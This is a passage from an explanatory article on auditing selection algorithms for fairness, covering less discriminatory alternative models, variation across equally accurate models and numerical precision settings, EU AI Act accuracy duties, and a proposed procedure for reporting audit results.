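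The resulting rule treats every applicant's grades and scores alike, which Cai considers legally safer than applying different criteria to different groups after scoring. But choosing the weights to reach a racial target could itself prompt a disparate treatment claim. The weights also fit one applicant pool, so they might miss the targets the following year.

### The hospital's own algorithm

Auerbach and colleagues tested whether the hospital could have used a less discriminatory algorithm. They split the patients randomly into two halves, trained a new model on one half and compared it with the existing algorithm on the other. Each could select about 3% of patients. The researchers wanted the new model to select sicker patients on average from each racial group, with a smaller difference between the two groups' averages.

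They repeated this with seven random splits. On average across the splits, the results for their random forest were:

| | Existing algorithm | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per selected Black patient | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Illnesses per selected White patient | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Difference | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The improvement was statistically significant (median p = 0.0001). The researchers could also conclude that it was possible to reduce the difference by 64% without selecting patients who were less sick from either group.

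This is much closer to what a court would need than a selection compiled in hindsight, because the researchers tested a usable model on patients it wasn't trained on. But most of the improvement probably comes from predicting illness instead of cost, so the result doesn't show that the hospital could have found a fairer selection by choosing among equally good models of the same target. The fairness measure also compares average illness among the people selected, so it has the same weaknesses as the illness ratio described earlier.

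The result also depends on which purpose the hospital can legitimately pursue. When the researchers redefined accuracy as selecting patients with high future costs, their test no longer showed that an improvement was possible. A hospital would therefore have a stronger defence if it could persuade a regulator that the programme's legitimate purpose was to save money.

A negative result is harder to interpret. It could mean that no better algorithm exists, that there is too little data to detect one, or that the researchers used a poor search method.

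### Why a fairer model can fail on new applicants

Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap favours models whose gap came out small by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of eight percentage points, and a firm tests each one on 500 people from each of two groups. If about a quarter of people are selected, chance typically moves each measured gap by about 2.7 points. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be only about one point, but that model's gap on new applicants would be about eight. Models tested on the same people tend to have similar errors, which makes the underestimate smaller. Testing on 100 times as many people would cut the underestimate to a tenth.

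On the credit data in Laufer and colleagues' experiment, the model with the smallest gap in the first test also had the smallest gap in the second only 0.4–1.8% of the time, about as often as picking one of the 100 models at random would. On the income data, this happened 30–73% of the time. A firm that searches honestly will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer than the one it adopts. Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing firms for this.

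Searches can also be dishonest. In *D-Hacking*, Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Yasmine Hall (2024) warn that firms can manipulate the results if they only have to report improvements on the data they used to build their models. A firm could try many models and report the one that happens to look fair. The person suing could similarly use data from after the model's launch to pick out a rival model that nobody could have singled out beforehand.

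Splitting the data doesn't fully prevent this, because an analyst can keep trying new splits. With a 5% chance of a false positive each time, ten independent attempts would give a 40% chance of at least one. Auerbach and colleagues therefore use the median result from several splits and require it to pass a stricter threshold. They prove that, with enough splits, this method is harder to manipulate than using a single split.

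Testing on people from a later period is closer to real use. Singh and Castillo used data on 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons, training their models on people released between 2010 and 2018 and testing them on everyone released in 2019. Their search minimised the largest difference in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They report that their models had smaller differences and predicted better than the tool in use.

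### When nobody knows what happened to the people rejected

The hospital data include later illnesses even for patients who didn't get a place, but a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 250 people, of whom 219 repay. A challenger proposes a fairer selection that keeps 200 of them, including 175 who repaid, and replaces the other 50 with rejected applicants. Between 175 and 225 people in the new selection would have repaid, so its utility could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, and nobody can tell even in hindsight whether it matches the original 0.876.

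Liu and colleagues have developed two ways to test for a less discriminatory alternative in such cases. One makes no assumption about the missing outcomes. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, it checks whether the existing algorithm could be among the best available under at least one pattern of those outcomes. If it couldn't, the method constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The October 2026 draft is preliminary, and the researchers are still working on software and practical applications.

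Their other method gives more precise answers but assumes that approved and rejected people with the same records would have had similar outcomes. It also requires everyone to have had some chance of approval, which strict top-k selection doesn't provide. A lottery would give that chance to everyone entered in it, so a lender that used one near its cutoff would later have better evidence about whether a fairer rule was available there.

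## What should a fairness audit report when several selections are equally good?

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 250 places, 400 of them from group 1 and 600 from group 2. The 250 highest scores belong to 82 people from group 1 and 168 from group 2, so the programme selects 20.5% of group 1 and 28% of group 2. The ratio of these rates is 0.73, so the programme fails the *four-fifths rule*, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact.

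Moving five places from group 2 to group 1 would raise the ratio to (87/400)/(163/600), or just over 0.80, and the programme would pass. In the hospital experiment, two good models typically filled between 5 and 25 of 250 places differently. The result of this audit could therefore depend on which good model the institution chose.

An audit should still report the selection the institution made. It should also show how much the figures for each group vary across the other selections the institution could reasonably have made, and how many people's results depend on which selection it chose.

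The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978 and the federal government is now abandoning. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion calling the guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional, and the Office of Personnel Management has removed references to them from its regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's plan to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Rescinding the guidelines would leave employers without an official benchmark for how large a disparity matters, though the employment statute would still ban disparate impact.

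### One model, several selections

A single model can produce more than one selection. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, records, cutoff and audit code the same, but changed how the computer calculated the scores. Computers round numbers when they calculate, and the amount of rounding depends on the number format. A 64-bit format keeps about 16 significant digits and a 32-bit format about seven, while some faster formats keep three or fewer. Zhang and Chu call the full set of choices about how to calculate the scores, including the software and hardware, a *numerical execution contract*.

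The tests had two tiers. Tier 1 changed only the arithmetic and left the model's stored weights unchanged. Tier 2 used the low-precision configurations that companies use to run models more cheaply. These can also round the weights or change the software, so their effects can't be attributed to arithmetic alone.

Zhang and Chu tested three kinds of statistical model and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters. The models predicted people's incomes, employment, mortgage approvals and readmission to hospital within 30 days. Zhang and Chu then audited the results by race, sex and other characteristics, using the four-fifths rule, several statistical tests and a tolerance of 0.05 for gaps between groups. They chose this tolerance as a diagnostic, not as a standard of fairness.

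Strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions on any of three processors. A faster Tier 1 setting, which rounds numbers to about three digits before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia processor and 39 on another. Only 22 decisions changed on both, so who was affected depended partly on the hardware.

Tier 1 changed no audit verdict under the tests the researchers had specified beforehand. When they weighted people to represent California's population, one gap rose from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one processor and 0.0503 on the other, exceeding the tolerance of 0.05. That gap was already so close to the tolerance that almost any change could have pushed it over.

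Tier 2 had larger effects. The 8-bit format FP8 changed 3,654 of the smaller language model's decisions, or 1.8%. Some Tier 2 configurations also changed whether a gap was within the 0.05 tolerance, but none changed the result of a four-fifths test.

Retraining changes far more decisions than Tier 1 arithmetic does. When Zhang and Chu retrained a small neural network with a new random seed, between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions changed, depending on the task, compared with at most 0.04% in Tier 1. Auditors with limited time should therefore examine alternative models before they examine the effects of rounding, unless the institution is about to move its model to a low-precision system.

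### Fixed cutoffs and fixed numbers of places

The verdict changed most clearly for the larger language model, which predicted whether each of 20,000 people was employed. The table compares men and women. The *error-rate gap* is the difference between men and women in either the share of employed people the model selects or the share of people without jobs it selects, whichever difference is larger.

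| Calculation | Share selected | Gap in selection rates | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | 44.7% | 0.0567 (fails) | 0.0515 (fails) |
| FP8, same cutoff | 54.4% | 0.0417 (passes) | 0.0394 (passes) |
| FP8, same number selected | 44.7% | 0.0541 (fails) | 0.0481 (passes) |

FP8 raised most people's scores, so many more cleared the cutoff. Of the 2,156 decisions that changed, 2,044 were new selections. When Zhang and Chu selected the same number of people under both calculations, FP8 failed the test of selection rates. It still passed the other test, but the difference from the strict calculation could be due to chance. They conclude that the verdict depends on the configuration, not that FP8 is fairer.

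Selecting more people can improve a fairness measure even if nobody's rank changes. In the example with 1,000 applicants, suppose that both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread. Selecting the top 450 people from the same ranking instead of the top 250 would raise the ratio of the groups' selection rates from 0.73 to about 0.81. The programme would look fairer by that measure but less fair by the difference between the rates, which would grow from 7.5 to 9.5 percentage points. A programme with only 250 places couldn't accept the extra 200 people anyway.

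Zhang and Chu's readmission data illustrate the opposite problem, a fixed cutoff that selects too few people. The cutoff was meant to flag the 10% of hospital stays with the highest scores. With the smaller language model, FP8 reduced the share flagged from 10.2% to 6.2% and changed 822 decisions. When the researchers fixed the number at 1,994 stays instead, 232 of them were different under FP8, or about 12% of the places. (These figures show how sensitive the selection was, not that patients suffered, because this model predicted readmission little better than chance.)

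For a programme with a fixed cutoff, such as a lender that approves every applicant above a certain score, a change in the number selected is a real effect, and the audit should report it. If the number of places is fixed instead, the auditor should rerank the whole pool under each calculation and select the same number every time, because otherwise the audit measures a programme of a different size.

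An audit also needs a rule for breaking ties. Under one low-precision format, 181 hospital stays tied at the cutoff score. Across 200 random orderings of the ties, the number of changed decisions ranged from 112 to 146. An auditor who broke ties by the order of the records could get a different result by sorting the file differently.

### Telling people that models disagree about them

Group figures don't show which individuals could have had a different result. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that the EU's AI Act calls for this information too. The Act requires "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and essential services, to be appropriately accurate. Providers must document the accuracy for "specific persons", and Frohnapfel and colleagues reason that if equally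 accurate models disagree about someone, none of their predictions for that person is reliable.

One proposed measure is the *conflict ratio*, the share of good models that disagree with the majority about a person. If 70 of 100 good models accept an applicant and 30 reject them, the ratio is 0.30. A second measure, *δ-ambiguity*, is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. When δ is zero, it is the share of people about whom any two models disagree, much like top-k ambiguity for selections. Institutions could then have a human reviewer decide the most disputed cases instead of deciding them automatically.

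A provider could challenge this reading of the law by arguing that accuracy figures for each group are enough, since the Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act doesn't explain how to choose the individuals, and technical standards on accuracy were still unfinished when they wrote.

The duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. Either date could apply to a hospital's selection tool, depending on whether it counts as a medical device.

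The conflict ratio has two weaknesses when places are limited. It treats someone whom 30% of models select the same as someone whom 70% select, although the person selected by 70% has a much stronger case for a place. An audit should therefore report the share of models that select each person. The ratio is also zero for anyone whom every model rejects, so the qualified patients whom every model missed in the hospital experiment would look like clear-cut cases.

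### How many models does an audit need?

An auditor can't examine every good model, but a few hundred varied ones may be enough to find most of the people whose predictions depend on the choice of model. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this with small decision trees on the COMPAS data about reoffending, where an existing algorithm can list the whole Rashomon set. That set has more than 2 million trees, and their predictions differed for 52% of people. The predictions of 500 trees trained in the ordinary way differed for 44%. The researchers call this close, but in a test set of 2,763 people, the smaller set would miss about 235 people whose predictions depend on the model.

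Varying the models matters more than training many of them, as in the hospital experiment. In a test on artificial data, half the people had records unrelated to their outcomes, so good models should have split evenly on them. Training 10,000 trees on the same records failed to show much of this disagreement, while training 200 on different resamples showed most of it.

The tolerance also affects the result. In that test and another on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted decision trees up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from models that an institution would have good reason to reject.

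Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, give a mathematical reason why small sets can work. By "auditing" they mean choosing which predictions to send to a human expert, not comparing groups. They average several models' scores for a person and calculate

consistency = distance of the average score from 0.5 − average change in the models' scores when the person's record changes slightly.

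Someone with an average score of 0.80 and an average change of 0.05 has a consistency of 0.25. The system sends people with low consistency to the expert. In experiments with fine-tuned language models, averaging several models left far fewer mistakes unchecked than relying on one, but sent moderately more cases for review.

Banerjee and colleagues also prove that if a person has high consistency across the full set of good models, a small random sample of those models will probably show high consistency too. Suppose every model's score for the person is within 0.1 of the average, and slightly altering the record never moves a score by more than 0.1. Then a sample of 40 models and 40 altered copies of the record has at least a 96% chance of giving a consistency no more than 0.1 below the person's consistency in the full set. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take about 160 of each. These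 bounds are cautious, and smaller samples did well in the experiments.

The guarantee applies only to people the models already largely agree on, but the people who matter most in a fairness audit are those near the cutoff. The guarantee also assumes a cutoff of 0.5. With a fixed number of places, the cutoff differs between models, so the auditor would have to compare each person's score with the cutoff of the model that produced it.

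### A reporting procedure

Nobody has yet tested the procedure below as a whole. It adapts Zhang and Chu's protocol for numerical settings to the choice of models and selection rules, and adds the hospital experiment's findings about limited places.

1. **Fix the pool and the number of places.** The auditor also decides in advance how to break ties, which groups to compare and which measures to use. In Zhang and Chu's mortgage data, all three changes between passing and failing the 0.05 tolerance depended on a category for joint applicants of different sexes or ethnicities, and disappeared when the researchers left that category out.

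2. **Declare the admissible models and rules before calculating any group results.** A model should qualify because its expected utility is close enough to the best on past cases, not because its selection turned out well in hindsight. The list should include the deployed system, models trained on varied data, and any lottery the institution would be willing to use. Zhang and Chu want the auditor to make this list, because one drawn up by the institution would certify only the institution's own choices.

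3. **Report the deployed selection, then the range.** For each group measure, the audit gives the lowest and highest values across the admissible list, and the share of the list that passes.

4. **Report sampling error separately.** The range shows how the result would differ for the same applicants under other models. Sampling error shows how it might differ with other applicants under the same model.

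5. **Count the people whose selection is unstable.** The audit gives the number in each group whom some admissible models select and others don't, and the share of models that select each person.

6. **Follow up the people whom every model rejects.** Once outcomes are known, the audit counts how many of them were qualified, again by group.

The table applies these steps to the example of 250 places, with invented results for five admissible models.

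| What the audit reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates, deployed model | 0.73 |
| Range across the five models | 0.69 to 0.80 |
| Models that pass the four-fifths rule | 1 of 5 |
| Sampling interval for the deployed model | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| People with unstable results, group 1 | 32 of 400 (8%) |
| People with unstable results, group 2 | 28 of 600 (5%) |
| Qualified people no model selected, group 1 | 42 of 120 (35%) |
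| Qualified people no model selected, group 2 | 44 of 200 (22%) |

Four of the five models fail the four-fifths rule and one passes, so the result depends on the model. The sampling interval is much wider than the range across models, so the institution can't be confident that the model would fail with next year's applicants. But the 0.73 is exact for this year's applicants, and sampling error is no reason to doubt it.

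Zhang and Chu found a similar relationship. Differences between Tier 1 settings were at most about 9% of the width of the sampling interval. In the first set of tests, Tier 2 configurations changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that sampling error had left open, and none of the other 43. In an exploratory test with another cutoff, however, FP8 passed where the reference had failed by more than sampling error could explain. A clear result from one configuration therefore suggests that another will give the same verdict, but doesn't guarantee it.

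The last two rows of the table are the most worrying for group 1. Its qualified members are more likely than group 2's to miss out under every model, so switching models wouldn't help them. There are 320 qualified people for 250 places, so some would miss out anyway, but the shortage doesn't explain the difference between the groups. The institution should look for gaps in its records, such as missing diagnoses for people who rarely see a doctor.

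### Choosing whichever selection passes

Once an institution knows that some selections pass, it may choose one of them. Zhang and Chu call the numerical version of this "contract shopping". Being able to choose between models makes this easier. Suppose the number of places that good models give to group 1 follows a bell curve, with an average of 82 and a standard deviation of two. Among five models, the one that gives the group the most places would give it about 84 on average, which still fails. Among 100 models, it would give the group about 87, which is just enough to pass.

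An institution can also exploit a lottery by repeating it until the result passes the audit. Suppose it gives 188 places to the highest scorers, 57 of them in group 1, and fills the last 62 places by an equal-chance lottery among the next 124 people, 50 of whom are in group 1. Group 1 gets 82 places on average, but about one draw in 20 gives it 87 or more. If passing requires 87, an institution that held 20 draws and kept the one with the most places for group 1 would have about a 64% chance of passing. The auditor should therefore test the average result of the lottery, and the institution should commit to a single draw that others can witness.

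Institutions should be allowed to choose the fairer model, because they may have a legal duty to seek less discriminatory alternatives. But they should finish searching for it on past cases before the auditor tests the chosen model on new applicants.

An institution could also use the range to excuse a disparity. A good model with a smaller disparity is a reason to consider switching, so an institution whose model has a ratio of 0.73 cannot defend it by pointing to one that reached 0.80 and dismissing the difference as noise. Zhang and Chu similarly warn against dismissing a real disparity as numerical noise. If every admissible model fails, the variation between them gives no reason to discount the failure.

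### Access and cost

Many auditors can't train alternative models because they can only send records to a deployed system and see its outputs. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study how to estimate differences between groups with this limited access. An auditor could send enough records to reconstruct the model, but that would also let the auditor copy it. Their method instead uses records to compare people from different groups, and is meant to show where the disparities are without revealing the whole model.

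An owner might also change some answers to hide a disparity. The method can still work if the chance of a false answer stays below one-half, but it needs more questions. An owner who falsified most answers could defeat it.

This kind of access can work well for a fixed cutoff, where each answer depends on one person's record. When places are limited, whether an applicant gets in also depends on how the others scored, so the auditor needs the scores or ranks of the whole pool. An auditor with access only to the deployed model also can't tell which people another good model would select. For that, the institution would have to keep several alternative models, as Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest, or give the auditor training data under a confidentiality agreement.

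Group comparisons require data on characteristics such as race, which institutions may be reluctant to collect or share. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the EU's July amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

Scoring the same people several times is usually cheap. With the smaller language model, Zhang and Chu paid the equivalent of $42.49 per million decisions for strict 32-bit arithmetic, compared with $5.63 for a common low-precision format. For a pool of 1,000 people, the strict calculation would cost about four cents with the smaller model and about 40 cents with the larger one. This could matter to a company that scores hundreds of millions of people, but not to a hospital filling 250 places. If an outside company runs the model, though, the auditor may be unable to verify which numerical settings it uses.

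Finding qualified people among those rejected is likely to take more work, because someone has to check what happened to them. The institution can reduce that work by following up a random sample. In the example, the five models together reject 720 people, of whom 86 (12%) are qualified. A random sample of 200 would typically estimate that share to within about four percentage points. That would be enough to reveal a large problem, but comparing the two groups reliably would take a larger sample.
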